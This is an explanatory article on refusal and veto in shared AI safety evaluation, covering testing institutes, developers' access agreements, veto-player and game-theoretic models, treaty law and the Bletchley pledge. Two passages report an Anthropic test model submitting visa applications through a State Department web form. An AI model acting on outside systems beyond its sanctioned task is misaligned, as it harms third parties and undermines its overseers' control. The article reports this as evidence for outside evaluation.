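# Refusal and Veto in Shared AI Safety Evaluation: Telling Obstruction from Legitimate Non-Participation

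## Shared AI safety evaluation and the ways of staying out of it

Shared AI safety evaluation is the testing of advanced AI systems under arrangements that several developers or states accept. Before releasing a new model to the public, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic gives it to a government institute or a private research group, whose staff try to find out what it can do, such as break into a computer network or help with a biological weapon. Some developers also tell the authorities when a model has caused trouble, and let outsiders check their claims about their safety practices. Governments compare testing methods and have tried testing models jointly.

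Shared AI safety evaluation rests almost entirely on consent. A developer that keeps an unreleased model to itself usually breaks no law, and neither does a state that stays away from a joint body. But a single absence can matter a great deal if the absent party controls what the others want to test. The problem became practical in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's testing institute before release, a request it dropped in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anyone responding to a refusal needs to decide whether it is non-participation, meaning that the party stays out or leaves and the others carry on, or obstruction, meaning that its conduct prevents or seriously weakens the shared arrangement without adequate justification. That depends first on what the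 party was asked to give.

### What a participant hands over

A shared evaluation regime can be used for common testing, verification and incident-sharing. These place quite different burdens on participants, and a company may readily accept one but balk at another.

Common testing means that outside evaluators run the same or comparable tests on models from different developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, has agreements to do this with five American companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing done before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing. The company provides access to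 the model and often also supplies a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard held against one question, but very little about what the model knows. To measure the model's underlying capability, the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse, which is presumably also the version a developer would least want leaked.

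In verification, someone other than the party concerned checks that its claims about a model are true or that it has complied with a rule. For example, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on the companies' safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire that auditor by the end of the month and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

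Such an auditor needs more than access to the model. Checking whether a company monitors its systems as it claims requires internal documents, logs, test records and staff who will explain them. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, who are to have access like that of employees. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products, which is a potential conflict of interest.

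In incident-sharing, a participant passes on records of what went wrong. Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026, and one more in May. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In a case like this, the company reports what its model did, when, to whose systems, and whether the behaviour has stopped. Incident-sharing is the hardest of the three contributions for anyone else to check, though it may look the least demanding. An institute that has asked for a model knows when it has not received one, but a government that has received no incident report cannot easily tell whether nothing happened or a company failed to report it.

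### The bodies that test

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, after the first international AI safety summit, and called it the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests the most advanced models for capabilities and the risk of misuse. In an early account of its work, UK AISI listed published results for four large language models, several pre-deployment tests, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and a memorandum with its American counterpart under which the two had begun joint testing. Developers have continued to sign agreements with it since. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced one in May 2026, on the same day as an agreement with the American body.

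That American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set out how it would receive major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

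In the autumn of 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The older abbreviation is still more familiar. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also directs the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". So the agency that represents the United States in shared testing must also resist some of the regulation that other governments might want to base on that testing.

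CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November 2026 the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Both institutes belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It dates from November 2024, and its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator.

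The Network ran a multilateral testing exercise, and NIST announced the findings at the launch, but the Network now mainly produces advice on method. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out around the time of a members' meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, how to keep results from different evaluators comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance, so that a weak score reflects the model and not a poorly designed test. A state that takes part in this work contributes expertise and staff time. The most advanced models mostly belong to companies, so a government's membership does not by itself give testers access to any of them.

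Other evaluators are private, and most are nonprofits. METR works on unreleased models from several developers, SecureBio tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, brings such organisations together. These evaluators have no public authority and work on whatever terms the developer grants. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models, and to products whose computing costs it does not fully pay, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

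### What is voluntary and what is law

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the center had no permanent basis in statute as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. UK AISI's pre-release testing is also voluntary, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Network issues guidance. The White House accord is voluntary, though President Trump described it as "morally binding".

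In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, but it had not released the text by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy makes refusals harder to judge, because outsiders cannot look up what a company has declined to follow.

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law anywhere required developers to submit to third-party evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require it. The Act does give regulators enforcement powers of their own, which a later section discusses.

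The status of incident reporting in the United States is less clear. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News found no indication of how the government would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still describing a reporting process that it had yet to develop, and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The declaration was probably a strong demand from people with considerable leverage, and not yet a federal rule that a court could enforce.

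### The forms a refusal takes

A formal veto is a right, under a body's rules, to block a decision by voting against it or objecting. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have one. AI testing has so far had few decisions that a formal veto could block, because most of the agreements that matter are between one company and one agency, and nobody votes on them.

The de facto veto is much more important. It is the power to stop a regime, with no formal right to do so, by withholding something the regime needs. For pre-deployment testing, that is the model. Even an institute with money, skilled staff and excellent methods can't test a model it can't access. But when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone may download, CAISI could assess it without first signing an agreement with Z.ai. Developers that keep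 their parameters private have a much stronger veto, and so does any developer before release. A party whose consent is needed and who withholds it, whether on principle or to win better terms, is a holdout.

The simplest way to refuse is never to join. When CAISI announced its agreements of May 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part, but the five companies it counted did not include Meta. The following month, the government was reportedly urging Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Although Meta had stayed out in the spring, it signed the White House accord in September, including the provision for an external auditor.

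More often, a party participates only in part. A developer can offer the public version of a model but withhold the version without safeguards, or admit testers from one country but not another. States do this too. The United States remained a member of the Network in 2026 while its institute stopped publishing research, and in August Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing. But some withholding is good practice. In a piece for the Network, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but still wants evaluators to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, such as data on chemical or biological hazards.

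Delay is harder to recognise as refusal because the company has formally agreed to the evaluation. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release and narrowed the scope of its assessment, but got only four days. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common. This doesn't prove that a company wants the tests to fail, as release schedules are tight for everyone. But access is less useful to an evaluator when it comes too late to affect the release.

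A party can also withdraw, and it can do so undramatically. The Associated Press observes that the big developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The renegotiation of the 2024 memoranda is a milder case, since the participants stayed but changed the terms.

Finally, a state may forbid its developers to take part. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Such a ban would presumably cover a foreign testing institute even if it wasn't aimed at testing. The company may be willing to take part in such a case, and a critic who blames it is blaming the wrong party. The September request to withhold models from Britain was weaker than a ban. A company that goes along with a request has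 still made a choice, at least formally, even if refusing the White House would have harmed it.

### Parties that nobody invited

Exclusion can look just like refusal. China is not among the Network's ten members, but the membership list alone doesn't show whether it turned down an invitation or never received one. If it declined, someone might try to persuade it to join, but if it was never invited, the existing members would first have to agree to invite it. Likewise, a small developer with no testing agreement may never have been offered one. Before calling anyone a holdout, one should be able to point to an invitation, its terms, and the answer.

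### The starting point

A company or state has to take part in shared evaluation only if a law or its own promise requires it. An unreleased model is the developer's property, so the developer may decide who sees it. States join common bodies by consent. A party with no obligation to take part owes no explanation for staying out, and its silence is not evidence of bad faith.

Promises change this, but only within their terms. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions that no court would enforce, but if a company signs one and then withholds its next model, the party it made the promise to, and only that party, has a fair grievance. Anthropic's 2024 memorandum provides for access by the American institute, and nothing in NIST's account of it entitles the British one to see a model. UK AISI depends on its own arrangements with the major developers, which its director, Henry de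 Zoete, called "long-standing arrangements" in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Whether a company has broken faith with the British institute therefore depends on what those arrangements promise.

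## How one refusal can stop or weaken a shared regime

Whether a refusal blocks a shared regime is a separate question from whether the refuser had a right to refuse. A developer that promised nothing can still halt the regime, and a broken promise may do little harm. Deciding whether a refusal blocks the regime is usually easier because it doesn't require judging anyone's motives. A refuser has blocking power if the rules require its consent, if it controls something the regime can't get elsewhere, or if its absence makes the others leave.

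### What the rules require

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an actor, either one person or a body that decides by majority, whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis developed the idea to compare national governments. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, as the American president does, and others are parties in a governing coalition. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises and as their positions move further apart. It also becomes harder when each is internally united, because a divided body can often find a majority for some version of a proposal that a united one would reject in every form.

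Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, uses the term "winset" for the set of outcomes that every veto player would accept in place of the status quo. If the ten members of the Network had to agree unanimously on a common test, the winset would include only tests that even the most reluctant member preferred to having no common test. That member may never need to refuse openly, because the others will already have weakened the proposal to win its agreement.

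Under majority voting, a member with a single vote cannot block a decision alone. Weighted votes can restore that power. If a decision needs eight votes out of ten, for example, a state that holds three can block it alone. Under a minimum-participation rule, a regime starts once enough parties have joined, so one party's refusal can block it only if too few others are willing to join.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a built-in secure processor that could enforce an international agreement. In the basic scheme, a small group of major states must all sign every update to the rules, and each update expires after a set period, such as three months. If the chips locked when an update expired, one state could stop the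 whole industry, or threaten to, by not signing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules, so that a single state could block new rules but not end the old ones. Similarly, any party can end a testing agreement that lapses unless every party renews it, but if the agreement continues by default, a party that wants to leave can usually remove only itself.

A participant's formal consent can also turn out to be unnecessary or insufficient. Tsebelis points out that a government can sometimes bypass a coalition party. A minority government can look for votes elsewhere in parliament, and an oversized coalition includes parties whose votes it doesn't need. Conversely, party leaders may agree on a law that their own members then vote down. Both situations have equivalents in shared testing. A signatory's exit changes little if nobody urgently needs to test its model,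 and a developer's agreement may not be enough if its government objects. When the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to hold models back from Britain, it became, in effect, another veto player in arrangements that until then had needed only the consent of the developer and the British institute.

According to Ganghof's (2003) review, this research shares the premise that an actor with a veto will use it to further its own interests. The actor may block a harmful proposal, but it may also demand payment for its agreement. Tsebelis leaves such payments out of his analysis, but they are central to the problem of holdouts.

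### Five developers: an invented example

Suppose five developers are considering a shared testing regime. The figures are invented. Each developer gains 1 for every participant, including itself if it joins, because all five learn something about risks and safeguards from tests of any model. Developers that don't join still get this gain. Before counting these gains, four of the developers lose 3 by joining, and the fifth loses 6 because it has more sensitive secrets to protect.

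If all five developers join, each gains 5, for a total of 25, and their costs total 18, so the group is 7 better off. The four low-cost developers each net 2, but the fifth loses 1. If the rules require all five to join, the fifth refuses, so the regime never starts and the other four each forgo 2.

The other four could pay the fifth to join. The fifth gains if it receives more than 1, and the four are still better off than with no regime if they pay less than 8 in total, so any payment between 1 and 8 benefits all five. A payment of 4, for instance, would leave the four with 1 each and the fifth with 3.

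The fifth can ask for much more than that. If it demands 7 and convinces the others that this is its final offer, each of the four has to choose between a net gain of 0.25 and nothing. Its threat to stay out is believable because, without a payment, it is better off outside. Tsebelis calls an actor that can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal an agenda setter. If the four could make the final offer instead, they might get the fifth to join for barely more than 1.

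Requiring unanimity also gives each of the other four a veto. A developer whose true cost is 3 could claim a cost of 6 and ask for compensation too, and the others couldn't easily check the claim. They may also quarrel over who pays, since each would rather the others did.

Now suppose the regime can start with four developers. The low-cost developers go ahead, each gaining 4 and paying 3, for a net gain of 1. The fifth gains 4 without paying anything. Economists call this free riding, a standard problem with public goods, which people can enjoy without contributing to them.

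| Arrangement | Net gain for each of the four | Net gain for the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must join, no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five must join, the four pay 4 between them | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Four are enough, the fifth stays out | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The total net gain is higher with the fifth developer out than when all five join, though its free ride may look unfair. Its participation would add 1 to each developer's gain, or 5 altogether, at a cost of 6. The other four would not pay it to join either, because its joining is worth 4 to them and it would want more than 5 to give up its free ride.

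So the same refusal, for the same reason, destroys the regime under one rule and does modest harm under another. Anyone blaming the fifth developer for the collapse should first ask why the rules required its consent.

A minimum can also be too low. With no minimum, a developer that joins gives up 3 and adds only 1 to its own gain, so nobody joins. With a minimum of three, three members would just break even, and a fourth developer would do better to stay outside. A minimum of four works because each of the four knows that the regime ends if it leaves. But each of them therefore still has a veto, and a minimum high enough to discourage free riding tends to create potential holdouts.

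The example assumes that developers decide once, whereas real ones can join late or leave. It gives the same result whether the fifth developer's cost of 6 reflects a serious security problem or a fear of embarrassing results. No payment would help if a government had forbidden that developer to take part. The example also treats all participants as equally useful and ignores competition between members and outsiders, although differences in usefulness and competition both greatly affect blocking power.

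### When nobody else has the model

A developer that withholds an unreleased model has a de facto veto that no voting rule can overcome. How much this blocks depends on what testers want to learn. If they want to know what that particular model can do, other developers' cooperation can't make up for the refusal. They can still study what frontier models in general can do, as long as other developers provide comparable ones. The refusal may hardly affect work on testing methods, since testers can often use older or open-weight models.

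Some aims do need everyone to take part. Economists call a good "weakest-link" when its benefit depends on the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. The invented example becomes a weakest-link case if each developer gains 5 when all five take part and nothing otherwise. Full participation has the same results as before, but if only four go ahead, each loses 3, so lowering the minimum to four doesn't help. A guarantee that no model on the market will help with a biological weapon comes close to this case, since a malicious user can pick the one that nobody has tested.

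It is unclear how many safety goals are like that. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that satisfactory responses to most or all of the catastrophic risks they discuss require adoption by "several or all relevant actors", but they don't specify which risks require all actors and which require only several. Testing four developers out of five probably still prevents some harm, because it can uncover dangerous models before release and show governments what to prepare for. Anyone who claims that a regime is worthless without one particular party should therefore have to explain why partial coverage achieves nothing.

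A de facto veto usually weakens once the developer releases the model, but a developer that uses a model only internally can keep its veto indefinitely.

### Whether the others stay

A regime may survive a refusal at first and then lose its members. In the four-member version of the example, each member nets 1. Suppose the outsider releases its models earlier because it has no testing delays, and each member loses 1.5 in business as a result. Each member is now 0.5 worse off than with no regime, so it has a reason to leave. This can happen even if the outsider doesn't intend it, or if the members only believe they are losing business.

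Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar choice for two actors, such as two states, that can either hold back or race to build artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They start with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept. Each actor gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

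They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, since a race raises the risk of catastrophe. They reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, and by racing if it expects the other to race.

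In a stag hunt, a refusal can do harm by changing what the other parties expect, even if the refuser gains nothing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the payoffs to express their arguments, so someone who rejects those arguments can restore the old payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn against relying much on anything except the order of the payoffs. The table therefore can't show how much doubt it takes for a cautious party to give up on cooperation, which one would need to know to judge the effect of a particular refusal.

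### How stable agreements about AI development would be

Aarne and Petrie try to calculate when a state would break an agreement to develop AI safely. Their model has two states or blocs, and continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, D the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P the probability that a state wins if it defects first. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Defection doesn't pay as long as

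W × (1 − D) × P < 1.

If W is 1.5 and D is 0.1, P has to be below 0.74, so a state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it broke the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would make such odds very unlikely, since P stays close to 0.5 if the other side can respond at once. For this reason, they see an advantage in agreements that are easy to leave. If chips enforced the rules automatically, a state that secretly found a way around them could pull ahead while the rules still held its rivals back. If states only check on each other, the rivals can abandon the agreement as soon as they detect a violation, so there is less to gain from leaving first. But such an agreement could also collapse very suddenly.

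The result depends heavily on the inputs. Aarne and Petrie base their value for D partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the danger would be higher without international coordination. But a state acts on its own leaders' beliefs. If those leaders see no danger, the threshold for P falls from 0.74 to 0.67. If they see a 10% danger but value winning at 2, it falls to 0.56.

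The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, and that correcting it could make defection more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.3, for example, the original threshold of 0.74 would drop to 0.68. They also say that no odds of winning would justify defection if D exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the danger therefore has to exceed one in three, not two in three, so agreements are more stable in this respect than they suggest.

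A leading state that never joins is a more serious difficulty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that joining may still make sense for a state with an 80% chance of winning the race. But with the values in their main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that state, while cooperating is worth 1. The danger from racing would have to be above about 17% for joining to be the better choice.

Their other solution is for the weaker state to offer concessions. It has good reason to do so, because its expected value from the race is only 0.27 with a 20% chance of winning. If the two states could transfer value without loss, any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 would leave both better off. This is the holdout problem again, and the party that can most easily do without the agreement can demand most of the benefit. In shared evaluation, that party is likely to be the developer with the best model.

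Both 2025 papers are about restraint in building AI, which is a much bigger sacrifice than letting someone test a model. A developer presumably gains less by refusing a test than by secretly breaking a development agreement, so the papers' thresholds don't carry over directly to testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an economic model that connects restraint with outside evaluation. In the model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

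Whether the firms hold back depends on how the danger compares with the profit they give up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms keep to the pace of safety research instead of racing, each firm's profit grows more slowly, by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger, measured as an effective rate of disaster, is below that figure, they can't sustain restraint. When it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

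The 2025 papers' assumption of a shared sense of danger therefore looks essential. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is too low, restraint fails however quickly each firm learns of the other's progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can depend on how quickly firms detect each other's progress. In one case they consider, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. The rival can then work at full speed unobserved and build a lasting lead before anyone responds, so restraint survives only if the delay in detection is short enough. They conclude that evaluators embedded in a company could help by shortening that delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related argument about states, warning that without early agreements to avoid secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden projects.

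A developer that shuts out evaluators may therefore do more than withhold a test result. Its rivals lose evidence that it is holding back, so they may speed up even if it is holding back. The strength of this effect among real companies is uncertain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates no danger before deployment, which is doubtful because one of Anthropic's test models has already sent visa applications to the US government. The two firms in their analysis also agree on how dangerous racing is. Among several companies that disagree about the danger, one company's refusal might matter less, or it might give the most sceptical of the others a reason to leave the shared regime.

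## Telling obstruction from ordinary refusal

Someone judging a refusal needs to know what effect it had and how the refusing party behaved towards the others. They can usually establish both before asking why the party refused. That order helps because almost every party accused of obstruction can offer a reason, and people easily mistake a good reason for proof that the party did not obstruct anything.

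### Five questions to ask in order

The procedure below is a synthesis and has no official standing. The question about promises draws on the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the main international rules on treaties. The question about effects builds on Tsebelis's work on veto players. The question about negotiation builds on the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), a dispute over the seabed. The questions about equal treatment and repetition are ordinary ways of reading a pattern of behaviour and have no legal authority behind them here.

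1. What did the party promise, and what does the law require of it? The answer should come from a text, and the text has to cover this kind of access, for this evaluator, at this stage of a model's life.
2. Did the party prevent others from acting, or did it only keep itself out? A developer that holds back its own model keeps itself out. A government that asks developers to hold back theirs, as the White House did in September 2026, steps into dealings between other parties.
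3. Did the party negotiate, answer and offer a substitute? It might offer a narrower set of tests, for example, or testing on its own premises.
4. Does the party treat comparable evaluators alike?
5. Did it act this way once, or does it do so repeatedly?

The answers show whether the regime has been seriously damaged, meaning that the others can no longer do something important that they would otherwise have done. They also show whether the party is at fault. A party is at fault if it broke a promise or a legal duty, interfered in dealings between others, or accepted a role in the regime and then failed to perform it through delay, silence or useless offers.

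A party's conduct is abstention if it involves neither serious damage nor fault, and non-cooperation if it involves only one of them. If it involves both, it is apparent obstruction. It becomes obstruction proper if the party's reasons are also inadequate, a question the next two sections cover.

| Class | Serious damage? | Fault? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | No | No | A small developer declines an invitation to join a testing scheme |
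| Non-cooperation | Yes | No | The only developer of a new kind of model never joined the scheme and keeps the model to itself |
| Non-cooperation | No | Yes | A member promises a safety report within a week and sends it after two months |
| Apparent obstruction | Yes | Yes | A member promises its model for a joint test, withholds it on the day, and the test collapses |

On this scale, a developer with no obligation to share its model does not commit obstruction by withholding it, however badly others need it. Neither does a holdout that demands a lot in return for joining. A government that finds this intolerable can pass a law, which would change the answer to the question about legal duties.

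A member that has agreed to work out the terms of a test has a duty at least to respond when the other members try to negotiate. An outsider has no such duty, though making an offer may still reduce the damage its refusal causes.

Suppose a developer has promised an institute ten working days with each new model but provides only two. If this happens once, and the developer offers the remaining eight days after release, a crowded release schedule could plausibly explain it. If it happens with four models in a row, while another institute gets its full ten days each time, shortening access has become a way of refusing.

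A developer that gives one institute access to a model and refuses another isn't necessarily obstructing evaluation, since the two institutes may differ in how well they protect secrets or in which laws apply to them. But unequal treatment does rule out some explanations for the refusal. The developer can't say that the model is too sensitive for any outsider to see, because it has already given the model to one.

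### What international law asks of states

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, in force since 1980, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. Article 35 requires the consent to be express and in writing. If a group of states made a treaty on joint testing, a state that stayed out would owe the members nothing under it, even if its companies had the best models.

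A rule can also bind states that never agreed to it if it becomes custom, but the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in 1969. States must have a settled practice of following the rule, and they must follow it because they believe the law requires it. The Court observed that states do many things almost invariably, but only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. By the same reasoning, a state that has let a foreign institute test its companies' models for years hasn't accepted a duty to continue just by doing so.

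Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from citing its domestic law to justify not performing. Article 31 requires states to read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning and in light of its purpose. So a state that promised testers "access" to a model could hardly satisfy the treaty by giving them ten minutes with it.

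Many treaties require a state to ratify them, or formally confirm its acceptance, after its representative has signed. Article 18 covers the period between signing and ratification. A signatory doesn't yet have to perform the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If the imagined testing treaty provided for inspection of past safety records, a state that had signed but not ratified could refuse an inspector for now, but it could not destroy the records. A signatory can end this duty at any time by making clear that it won't become a party.

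In the seabed case, the International Court of Justice was reluctant to find consent that a state had not formally given. West Germany had signed the 1958 convention on the continental shelf but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it had taken on the convention's obligations anyway, through its conduct and public statements. The Court said that only a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could support such a claim. Denmark and the Netherlands would have had to show estoppel, meaning that Germany had clearly accepted the rules and that they had relied on this to their detriment. The Court found no evidence of estoppel.

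The International Court of Justice held that Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands still had to negotiate with the aim of reaching an agreement, and not merely treat the talks as a formality. It said that talks are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". The Court found that the three states' negotiations in 1965 and 1966 had fallen short of this standard. Denmark and the Netherlands were convinced that the law was on their side and saw no reason to move, while Germany couldn't accept the result. The Court also repeated an older ruling that a duty to negotiate doesn't imply a duty to agree. A state that listens, makes serious proposals and then declines has met its duty to negotiate.

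A duty to negotiate needs a legal source. In the seabed case, it came from the law on dividing the continental shelf and from agreements the three states had made to settle the matter. The Court also called the duty an application of a principle underlying all international relations, the peaceful settlement of disputes. But that falls well short of saying that any state must negotiate about AI testing whenever another state asks.

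None of these rules binds OpenAI or Google. Article 1 of the Vienna Convention limits it to treaties between states, and the duty to negotiate in 1969 fell on three governments. A company's promise to a testing institute can have legal force only as a contract or under some other rule of domestic law. Even between governments, most texts about AI testing don't look like treaties. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders "affirm the importance of" working together, which is the language of a political declaration. The treaty rules are useful here because courts and diplomats have long used them to distinguish refusals that states are free to make from those that break a commitment. A critic may apply that distinction to a company, but can't use the treaty rules to claim that the company has acted illegally.

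### The Bletchley testing pledge

Reading the published statement first would have prevented a lot of argument about the summit at Bletchley Park, where political leaders and AI companies met on 2 November 2023. In that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. The statement lists ten industry participants, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

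In the statement, governments plan to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can, but no company promises to give any institute a model before release. The statement also gives governments a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for most of the companies present meant the US government. It preserves other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, so it doesn't exclude Britain, but it doesn't entitle Britain to anything either.

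The British government described the result in much stronger terms. On the same day, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he calls the agreement historic. The release also quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who welcomed the new British institute, but neither promised to provide models. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

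In late April 2024 Politico reported that the British institute had not received most of the expected access. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model by the newsletter's account, without any testing by the institute. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations.

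The newsletter treated this as a sign that companies can't be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers replied that they could find no such commitment. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the summit's session on testing, which had produced no specific commitments. The newsletter answered that Sunak's words made some verbal agreement likely, and that the companies hadn't denied making one when asked for comment. It concluded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of an informal agreement but no specific written commitment, and it rewrote its opening paragraph.

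Other writers were surer that there had been a promise but differed about its details. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* says four developers agreed to pre-deployment testing during the Bletchley summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* dates the commitment to before the summit and attributes it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta, one of the three companies the newsletter accused of falling short, isn't on that list. Outsiders should be slow to accuse anyone of breaking a promise when careful writers disagree about who made it and when.

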